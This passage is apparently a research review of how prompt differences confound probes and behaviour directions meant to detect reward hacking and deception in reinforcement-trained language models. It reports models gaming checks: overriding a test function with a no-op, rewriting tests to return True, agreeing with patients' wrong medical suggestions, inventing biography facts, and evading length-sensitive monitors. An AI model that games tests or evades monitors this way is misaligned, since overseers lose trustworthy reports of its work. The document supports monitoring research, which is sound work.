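# Prompt differences as a confound when probing reinforcement-trained language models for learned behaviours

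## What is a behaviour direction, and how is one found in a reinforcement-trained model?

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A behaviour direction is a direction in the space of those numbers that is meant to separate cases where the model shows a behaviour from cases where it does not. Researchers often look for directions for behaviours such as refusing a request, flattering a user or cheating on a test. With a reliable one, a developer could watch for the behaviour while the model runs, or push the model away from it.

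Developers have a particular reason to want such directions when they train a model with reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the model's answers, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This sometimes leads to reward hacking, where the model gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, known as a loophole, instead of doing the intended task.

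To find a behaviour direction, researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour and compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the two sets. The sets may also differ in other ways, such as in their prompts. A prompt is the text the model receives, including the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions. If most of the cheating examples came from one kind of prompt and the honest examples from another, the direction may capture the difference in prompts instead of the cheating. A prompt confound is a difference between prompts that correlates with the behaviour label, so that a classifier can score well by detecting that difference. Most experiments on this problem use models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and their results may not carry over to much larger models.

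### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, has 36 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which a 2026 review of the transformer-circuits framework writes as

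$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1}),$$

where the $h$ are the attention heads and $m$ is the feed-forward part. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the vector at one layer for one token.

In these models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its activation depends only on the text up to that point. Even late in a long response, every activation still depends partly on the prompt.

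### From labelled examples to a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Take the average activation of the examples with the behaviour, subtract the average of those without it, and use the result as the direction:

$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

A new activation $x$ gets the score $d \cdot x$, its projection onto the direction, so no training is needed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method "mass-mean" and notes that when the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair has in common.

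The other common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Logistic regression models the probability of the behaviour as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the resulting weight vector $w$ is the direction.

The difference in means and the direction found by a linear classifier can differ. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The behaviour raises the first by 1 and does not change the second, but random noise moves both together, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$. The best linear classifier points along $(1, -0.9)$. It gives heavy weight to the second coordinate, which the behaviour does not change, because subtracting it removes most of the noise from the first. Using terms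 from Haufe and colleagues, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a filter, the direction from which one can read the concept most easily, and the difference in means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

In practice, the difference in means and the logistic-regression direction can be nearly identical or very different. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B follows the user or the system message when the two conflict. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their average absolute cosine across layers was only 0.069, though both separated the two outcomes cleanly. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*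 (2026) found cosines of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. The cosine fell to 0.80 for honesty on Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more and a direction other than the difference in means could improve the classifier's separation more.

More than one direction can separate the two sets of activations cleanly, and the choice of method depends on the purpose. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* argues for using the pattern to specify a concept. Its supporting experiment used Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which the background correlates with the type of bird, and results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern. The difference in means may also be more stable than the probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) built directions from separate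 halves of a set of topics and measured how well they agreed. For English text on the model E2B, read at the last token, agreement was 0.858 for the difference in means and 0.516 for the probe weights, although the comparison used only one way of choosing layers and one fixed regularisation. Neither method protects against a confound, because each uses only the activations and their labels, which don't show why the two sets differ.

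### Scoring a direction

The usual metric for a direction is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that AUROC equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if three hacked responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the hacked response scores higher in five of the six possible hacked-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

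*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes an AUROC of 1.000 to mean that the model's internal state already encodes the distinction between two conditions. The score shows that the state encodes some difference between the positive and negative examples, but not which difference. If every positive example had one system message and every negative example had another, a probe that detected only the system message would also reach 1.000.

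### Where to read

A response may run to a thousand tokens, with an activation for each at every layer, so researchers have to choose a position. Many choose the last token of the prompt, as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* does. At that point the model has not written anything, so for a given checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) the activation depends only on the prompt. If the model answers the same prompt twice and cheats only once, the activation is the same both times. A direction found at this position can distinguish prompts, and it can predict cheating to the extent that the model cheats more often on some prompts than others, but it cannot distinguish a hacked response from a clean one to the same prompt.

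Reading the response tokens gets closer to the behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) labelled segments of responses, took the difference between hacking and other segments within each response, and averaged these differences over the training examples. It then projected every token onto the resulting direction. The paper suggests that the highest projection within a window may predict a hack better than the average, since a hack may show up as a short spike.

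The common compromise is to average activations over the whole response. However, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that logistic-regression probes on averaged or last-token activations were highly sensitive to response length, and that the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. Wong et al. switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

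### How GRPO reinforces a response

Most of the reinforcement training at issue here uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A scorer gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

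$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The number $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the algorithm has no direct information about which lines of a program led to the reward. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to training.

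### A model that rewrites its own test

Wong, Engels and Nanda, who wrote the monitoring paper, first described an environment that recurs throughout this literature in a December 2025 post, *Steering RL Training*. It trains Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. Each training step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 256 in total. A response earns a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code.

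The prompt mentions in passing that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. What the prompt leaves out is that the model can define a function with that name in its own answer, and that this definition then replaces the real one. A version of `run_tests()` that does nothing lets any program pass. Wong and colleagues sort the responses into five kinds:

| Category | What the code does | Reward if the code compiles |
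|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes the real tests and leaves `run_tests()` alone | 3.5 |
| Correct, attempted hack | Passes the real tests but also replaces `run_tests()` | 3.5 |
| Reward hacking | Fails the real tests and passes its own version | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | Replaces `run_tests()` but fails even its own version | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Fails the real tests and leaves `run_tests()` alone | 0.5 |

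An honest solution and a successful hack earn the same reward, 3.5. If four rollouts in a group hack and the other twelve fail, the mean reward is 1.25. Each hack then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards hacking. If eight rollouts hack and eight solve the problem, every advantage is zero. The algorithm learns nothing from this second group, but it can still be useful to a researcher as a mixed group, one with both hacked and clean rollouts.

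Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or roughly one attempt every four or five steps at 256 rollouts a step. That was enough for hacking to take over after about 80 to 100 steps in the runs that *Steering RL Training* describes. After 200 steps, the models hacked in 79% of evaluation responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The evaluation prompts varied the function's name, so the models had not just memorised the string `run_tests`. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of responses to the same kind of evaluation. Hacking is a good behaviour to find a direction for because it is rare before training, common afterwards, and easy to label by running the code.

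These conditions also make a confound likely. In the version of the environment without the loophole, the prompt does not mention an evaluation function. If hacked responses come from the loophole version and clean responses from the other, their prompts differ by one sentence, and the presence of that sentence is perfectly correlated with the label.

### Four things that can differ

At a fixed layer and position, an activation depends on the weights of the model that processes the text, the prompt, and the response up to that point. Two sets of activations can therefore differ in any of these three things. They can also differ in a fourth, the source of the response, which may be a particular checkpoint, another model or a human.

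- The prompt, system message included. The sentence about `run_tests()` is one example. The choice of problems is another, since a model may hack the hard ones and solve the easy ones.
- The response text. The behaviour itself belongs here, because a hacked response contains a fake test function. But hacked responses may also be longer than clean ones, or have more comments, or contain worse code.
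- The checkpoint that reads the text. The same words produce different activations in the model before and after training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for instance, extracted concept directions from a base model, from a version trained without access to a hack, and from a version trained with it.
- The source that wrote the text. Text is on-policy if the model under study wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. The source affects activations only through the words, but it can change many features of the wording at once, including ones unrelated to the behaviour.

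The checkpoint and the source need separate entries because they can differ. For the probe in *Steering RL Training*, reward-hacking models wrote the hacked responses, but the activations came from the base model. *Steering RL Training* also trained the probe on problems with three different loopholes and alternated the function names, so that no single prompt wording would reveal the label.

A direction isolates the behaviour only if researchers keep other factors the same in both sets of examples or let them vary equally in both. Hacked and clean rollouts from one mixed group share the prompt and the source, so if the same checkpoint processes them all, they differ only in the response text.

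## How does a difference between prompts get into the direction?

Suppose the hacked and clean responses come from two prompts, and the language model hacks more often on one than on the other. A simple model of an activation shows how much of the difference between the prompts ends up in the direction.

### An additive model of an activation

At a fixed layer, write the activation for one response as

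$$h = c + b\,v + p\,u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $c$ is the part of the activation that all the examples share. The number $b$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The number $p$ is 1 if the response answers prompt A and 0 if it answers prompt B. The vector $v$, which the researcher wants to find, is what the behaviour adds to the activation, and $u$ is what prompt A adds compared with prompt B. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else and averages to zero.

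Now take the average activation of the positive examples. Apart from noise, it is $c + \bar b^{+} v + \bar p^{+} u$, where $\bar b^{+}$ is the share of positive examples that show the behaviour and $\bar p^{+}$ is the share that answer prompt A. The negative examples have the same kind of average, with their own shares. Subtracting one from the other removes $c$ and leaves

$$d = (\bar b^{+} - \bar b^{-})\,v + (\bar p^{+} - \bar p^{-})\,u = \Delta b\, v + \Delta p\, u.$$

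If the labels are accurate, $\Delta b$ is 1, but $\Delta p$ is zero only if prompt A makes up the same share of both sets.

Collecting more data with the same mix of prompts reduces the noise in $d$ but does not change the term $\Delta p\,u$, which does not depend on the number of examples. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and each set has $n$ examples, the noise left in each coordinate of $d$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes it ten times smaller. The result is a more precise estimate of the same mixture of $v$ and $u$, and only a different mix of prompts changes $\Delta p$.

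### A worked example

Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal, with $|v| = 1$ and $|u| = 3$, so that changing the prompt moves the activation three times as far as hacking does. (The factor of three is made up. The real ratio depends on the model, the layer and the prompts.) The researchers use prompts A and B equally often, and the model hacks in 60% of its responses to A and 10% of its responses to B. In 200 responses, that makes:

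| | Hacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60 | 40 |
| Prompt B | 10 | 90 |

One way to get a direction is to subtract the average response to prompt B from the average response to prompt A. Then $\Delta p = 1$ and $\Delta b = 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so $d = 0.5v + u$. Its cosine with $v$ is $0.5/\sqrt{0.25 + 9} \approx 0.16$, so the direction almost entirely reflects the difference between the prompts.

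Labelling each response by what the model did is better, and gives $\Delta b = 1$. But 60 of the 70 hacked responses (86%) come from prompt A, compared with 40 of the 130 clean ones (31%), so $\Delta p \approx 0.55$. The prompt term has length $0.55 \times 3 \approx 1.65$ and the hacking term has length 1, so the prompt still contributes more to the direction than the hacking does, even though every label is correct. The cosine with $v$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.65^2} \approx 0.52$.

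If the researchers compare hacked with clean responses to A only, or to B only, $\Delta p = 0$ and the cosine is 1.

Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for every response to prompt A and 0 for every response to prompt B. If we pick one hacked and one clean response at random, there is a 59% chance that the hacked one comes from A and the clean one from B, in which case the detector ranks them correctly. There is a 36% chance that both come from the same prompt, and such a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.77, or $(1 + \Delta p)/2$ in general. A random held-out fifth of the 200 responses has, on average, the same mix of prompts, so the detector scores about 0.77 there too. Within either prompt, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

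The directions themselves show the same pattern. The next table shows how each direction scores on the pooled responses and within a single prompt when normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every coordinate.

| How the direction was built | Cosine with $v$ | AUROC, prompts pooled | AUROC within one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A minus prompt B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
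| Hacked minus clean, prompts pooled | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Hacked minus clean, same prompt | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On pooled data, both confounded directions have a higher AUROC than the true one. A researcher choosing by pooled AUROC would pick the direction in the middle row, or the contrast between prompts if the only alternative were the true direction.

The middle direction would also make a poor monitor. Ignoring noise, a clean response to prompt A scores 4.9 and a hacked response to prompt B scores 1.0, so any threshold low enough to flag the hacked response also flags the clean one.

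Real activations are more complicated than this. The vectors $u$ and $v$ may overlap, for instance because both the prompt and the hacked code mention tests. The behaviour may also add a different vector under each prompt, in which case a comparison within prompt A would find prompt A's version of $v$. With hundreds of prompts, $p\,u$ becomes a sum over everything in which the prompts differ. In all these cases, any prompt feature more common on one side than on the other still adds its own vector to $d$.

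Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced the effect deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a concept, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. On the skewed data, subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the concept's own average gave a direction that had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Topic therefore accounted for about 72% of the direction's squared length.

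Adding the skewed direction to the model's activations also produced worse output, with an AxBench score of 0.306 against 0.565 for the direction from balanced data. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the topic component from the skewed direction, the score rose to 0.583. They describe this as a toy experiment, and 90% is a heavy skew, but it shows that the topic component caused the drop, because removing only that component reversed it.

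### Trained probes have the same problem

Logistic regression also picks up the difference between prompts. In the worked example, the probability of hacking is 60% under prompt A and 10% under prompt B. The prompt is therefore good evidence about the label, and a classifier trained to predict the pooled labels will use it.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves the stronger result that a linear probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly and the extra feature does not improve accuracy. The proof is for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough.

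Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that all the hacked responses come from prompt A and all the clean ones from prompt B, and ignore the noise. A probe that uses only $v$ classifies everything correctly, with each class 0.5 away from the boundary. A probe along $v + u$ also classifies everything correctly, but with each class $\sqrt{10}/2 \approx 1.58$ away. The max-margin probe maximises this distance, so it points along $v + u$, and its cosine with $v$ is 0.32.

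The result holds only if the correlated feature separates the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary. If those examples include hacked and clean responses from both prompts, the condition fails, and in the noiseless example the max-margin probe would recover $v$. So it helps to have some of each behaviour under each prompt. But when activations are noisy and the prompts have different hack rates, the prompt still improves the predictions, and the probe gives it some weight.

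### Methods that use the system message as the contrast

The confound described so far arises by chance in sampling, but two common methods introduce it deliberately by telling the model in the system message either to show the behaviour or not to show it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, used instructed pairs to find a direction for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method and build on it. It works like this:

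1. Take a true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Write two system messages, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person.
3. Insert the statement as the model's response under each of them. The model does not generate it.
4. Drop the last five tokens, so that the response stops before it is clear whether the statement will be true or false.
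5. Train a logistic regression on the activations of the remaining response tokens to predict which system message came before them.

The probe's input excludes the activations of the system message. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which reuses the design, masks those tokens because they contain the words "honest" and "deceptive", which would make the task trivial. The prompt still affects the data, because the response tokens are identical in the two halves of a pair and their activations can differ only through what the attention layers bring in from the system message. In the additive model, $\Delta p$ is exactly 1.

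Defenders of the design would reply that the instruction to deceive is meant to put the model into a deceptive state, which the probe should pick up. The difference would then contain $v$ as well as $u$. But the method works only if the model represents an intention to deceive while it processes a true, unfinished sentence that it did not write. That representation must also be large compared with everything else the instruction changes, such as adding the word "deceptive" and having the model play a role.

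Some evidence supports the defenders. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on tests such as concealed insider trading, where the training instruction does not appear. They also trained 2,000 probes of their own on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system messages, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of system messages accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pair accounted for 71.0%, so the effect is not limited to small models. They interpret this as evidence that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of the facts. But we would also expect these results if each probe contained a large component specific to its own instructions, and the variance figures alone can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

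A test on new data can have the same flaw as the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* evaluates its deception probes on two outside datasets. In AI Liar, with 27 scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system message makes one of them a lie. In Roleplaying, with 371 scenarios, only the answers differ. A probe that detected only differences in the system message could score well on AI Liar but would score 0.5 on Roleplaying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes a similar comparison with one set of probes, first pairing each answer with the system prompt that produced it, then putting both kinds of answer under one shared prompt.

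### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to character traits such as sycophancy, using responses written by the model under study. A strong language model first drafts five pairs of system messages for the trait, with one message in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study then answers a set of questions, often 20, under every message, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The persona vector is the average activation over the response tokens of the encouraged answers, minus the same average for the suppressed ones.

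Later work has used the recipe widely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran it for 240 traits, with 2,400 responses on each side. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapted it to base models, which have not been trained as assistants, by replacing the system message with a description of a character called Alex. For the trait "evil", one version of Alex wants to make others suffer and the other has a strong ethical compass.

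Many versions of the recipe also filter the answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used Llama-3.2-3B, kept answers to encouraging messages only if they were rated above 50, and answers to suppressing messages only if they were rated below 50. This removes the cases where the model did not follow its instructions, which brings $\Delta b$ close to 1. But all the remaining positive examples still come from encouraging messages and all the negative ones from suppressing messages, so $\Delta p$ stays at 1. In the worked example, filtering the contrast between prompts this way raises the cosine with $v$ from 0.16 to 0.32. This is still below the 0.52 from pooling both prompts and labelling by behaviour, because the filter discards the hacked responses to B and the clean responses to A, which could have separated the behaviour from the prompt.

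We can split $u$ into a part that depends on the exact wording of a pair of messages and a part that every pair shares. If the wording parts are unrelated and of similar size, averaging over five pairs shrinks them to about 45% of their original length ($1/\sqrt{5}$). The shared part, which includes whatever the model represents when a developer has told it to have the trait, does not shrink. More pairs of the same kind would only estimate it more precisely.

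Averaging over the response tokens does not remove the instruction either. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes separate vectors from the prompt tokens, the last prompt token and the response tokens, and uses the response version in its experiments. As with instructed pairs, that version still contains information that reached the response tokens from the system message.

### Why researchers use these methods anyway

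The main advantage of using a pair of system messages is that it can produce 500 labelled examples in minutes, even for a behaviour that the model has never shown unprompted. Without the messages, collecting 500 examples at Qwen3-4B's starting hacking rate of 0.09% in the LeetCode environment would take more than 550,000 responses, and someone would have to know what the hack looked like to find the examples.

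A monitor meant to run during training has to exist before training starts. For their medical chat environment, Wong and colleagues therefore trained a sycophancy probe on data generated by the persona method, with system prompts that encourage sycophancy. The alternative was a probe trained on the environment's own hacks. For this, they sampled responses from three models that had already learned to hack during complete training runs, each of which took about 8 to 12 hours on an H200 graphics processor. A developer loses much of the benefit of a monitor if the model has to learn the hack three times before the monitor can be built.

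Prompt-based methods are a reasonable way to get a first candidate direction. But their labels mark whether the model was told to perform the behaviour, so researchers need separate evidence that the direction carries over to a reinforcement-trained model that hacks without being told to.

### Hints in the training prompt

Reinforcement training can create prompt differences even when nobody instructs the model to misbehave, because the loophole often adds text to the prompt. The three environments in Wong and colleagues' monitoring paper, all for Qwen3-4B, differ in this respect.

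In the coding environment, the added text is the phrase about `run_tests()`. This phrase is a confound only if the clean responses come from the version without the loophole.

The medical chat environment has a confound within a single version. The model answers patients' questions from an online forum, each ending with a leading suggestion, and half of these suggestions are wrong. For a question about habits that harm the teeth, the wrong suggestion is that smoking might strengthen the gums. A response earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The model hacks by agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so it can hack only on prompts where the suggestion is wrong.

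All the hacked responses therefore come from prompts with a wrong suggestion, while the clean responses come from both kinds. If the model hacks in a fraction $r$ of its responses to wrong suggestions, and all other responses count as clean, then the share of wrong suggestions differs between the two sets by

$$\Delta p = 1 - \frac{1 - r}{2 - r} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is 0.67. A detector that recognised wrong suggestions and ignored the response would then reach an AUROC of 0.83, and would still reach 0.75 if hacking were very rare. A probe can do this only to the extent that the model's activations reflect that the suggestion is wrong, and they may not for hard medical questions. The simplest way to rule out this shortcut is to compare sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses only on prompts with wrong suggestions.

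The biography environment adds no text to the prompt. The system message is empty, and the user asks for a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds up scores for correctness, detail and quality, with a penalty for overly simple prose. The detail score is the number of factual claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Wong and colleagues created the loophole by doubling the weight on detail from 1 to 2 and changing nothing else. The model learned to invent facts. Its average detail score rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96, while the share of its claims that the checker could confirm fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Training with equal weights raised that share to 0.49.

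A researcher can give the hacking model and the equal-weights model the same biography prompts, so the prompt term is zero. This makes a loophole in the reward weights easier to study with probes than one that needs a hint, although the two models still differ in their parameters, another of the four possible differences.

Hints are common in other setups too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with exploitable hints in the prompt, and varied how complicated the hints were. The model took longer to exploit the more complicated ones, but the reward ended up close to its maximum of 1.0 in every condition. If hacked responses from such a run were compared with clean responses to the plain problems, the prompts would again differ in whether they contained a hint.

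### Inoculation prompts

The confound is most severe when researchers add an instruction during training and remove it afterwards. For example, in inoculation prompting, a method from Wichers and colleagues (2025), the training prompt tells the model to use the loophole. Researchers hope the model will connect the hack with the instruction and not hack once the instruction is gone.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method in a small coding environment. The model is given a list of numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks it. The model hacks if the test passes but the original problem is unsolved, for example because it rewrote the test to always return True. The inoculation text describes this exact trick to the model.

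With that text in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked at rates near 100%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the text, almost all the hacking disappeared. They conclude that the behaviour depends on the prompt and that the models have not deeply internalised it.

The obvious way to get a hacking direction for such a model is to take hacked responses from the prompt with the instruction and clean ones from the prompt without it. Then $\Delta b$ and $\Delta p$ are both close to 1, and a detector that responds only to the instruction is nearly perfect. The design otherwise looks well controlled, because both sets of responses come from the same checkpoint.

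Comparing hacked and clean responses to the same prompt is possible, but it can take many rollouts to get both. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt. If the model hacks 99% of the time, independently in each rollout, only about 8% of these groups of eight contain both a hacked and a clean response. At a hack rate of 60%, about 98% do.

*Countdown-Code* also tried the opposite instruction, telling the model not to modify the test file. Comparing runs with and without this warning would confound the behaviour with the prompt in the same way. Another intervention subtracted a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever the model hacked. All the interventions brought hacking below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only the penalty runs used the same prompts as the untreated run.

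### Hard problems and easy problems

Even when every example has the same system message, the prompts still differ because the problems do. If the model hacks mostly on problems it cannot solve, hacked responses come mostly from hard problems and clean ones from easy problems. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, with the hard problems as prompt A and the easy ones as prompt B.

Hacking is likely to be more common on problems that the model cannot solve. In the LeetCode environment, a hack gets a higher reward than an honest attempt only if the honest attempt fails, so GRPO reinforces hacking most on those problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher model in *Countdown-Code*, had no such training in that environment but still cheated occasionally when it failed to find a solution.

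In several experiments, models tended to hack more when tasks were harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, for example Wordle with fewer guesses or the Tower of Hanoi with more disks. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard and harder versions of tasks in which models use tools. None of its 13 models hacked less on the harder versions. Some increases were tiny, such as from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the evidence comes from the consistency across models rather than from any single model.

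Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training set. All the unmonitored runs learned to hack on their standard set, which Qwen3-4B solved 20% of the time before training. On an easier set, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of the unmonitored runs learned to hack. This compares whole training runs, so it does not show which problems the model hacked within a run.

Hack rates also vary with features of the prompt other than difficulty, so matching the examples on difficulty alone would miss some differences. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found hack rates from 16% to 42% on different science benchmarks, and the order did not follow difficulty. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, was among the hardest and had the lowest rate. The paper suggests that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, but does not claim to have proven that this is the cause.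 It also found that weaker models hacked more often when they were stuck. In *EvilGenie* (2025), models hacked far more on ambiguous programming problems, where the tests reject some answers that a reader could consider correct, although there were only nine of these problems.

A property of the problem can affect a direction only if the model's activations reflect it, and they clearly reflect difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models. On problems from a mathematics competition, the probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty ratings at about 0.88. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 using activations from before the model had written anything. The model's own success rate was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. A probe for hacking can therefore find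 a strong, easily readable difficulty signal in the prompt alone.

Reinforcement training may strengthen that signal. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, the probe for human-rated difficulty became more accurate during training. This result comes from one small model trained on mathematics, with no loophole to exploit. If the same happens in an environment that the model learns to hack, a probe trained on pooled responses could improve from checkpoint to checkpoint because the model represents difficulty more clearly, even if its representation of hacking hasn't changed.

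Researchers who sort responses by whether the model succeeded can also accidentally sort them by class of problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an example from a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The failures fell mostly in one of the two classes, so subtracting failures from successes gave roughly the difference between "follows" and "contradicts". One remedy the paper lists is to balance successes and failures within each class. The equivalent for reward hacking is to balance hacked and clean responses within each problem, and mixed groups from GRPO already contain both.

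## What evidence shows that probes read the prompt?

An additive model shows that a difference between prompts could dominate the direction a probe finds, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in real language models. Researchers have inserted irrelevant words into prompts, rewritten prompts in a different format, removed text that reveals the behaviour, and examined cases where the model disobeyed its instructions. Most of these experiments used pretrained or instruction-tuned models, often with prompts that told the model how to behave, rather than models that had learned the behaviour through reinforcement training.

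### Words planted in the prompt

An early demonstration concerned methods that look for a direction without any labels. Burns and colleagues had proposed one called contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to find out what a model knows. It starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe $p$ to treat the two halves as a statement and its negation. For each pair, training minimises

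$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving both halves a probability of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to fit this pattern. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question fits the pattern perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is then $(h - h)^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0.

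The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked about the sentiment of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text at random. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, none of which had reinforcement training. On Chinchilla, CCS and two standard clustering methods classified the sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with it. The clustering methods sorted the texts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

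One of the clustering methods used the difference between the two halves of each pair. Both halves ended with the same planted word, so subtraction would have cancelled the word's effect if that effect were additive. The word evidently interacted with the rest of the text in a way that subtraction did not remove.

A more realistic version added a character called Alice, who gave a random opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent her opinion, since it could just be detecting whether her word matches the answer at the end of the text. In another version, example answers showed Alice deliberately getting questions about companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs matched her wrong answers on new company questions,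 though the clustering methods mostly stayed accurate.

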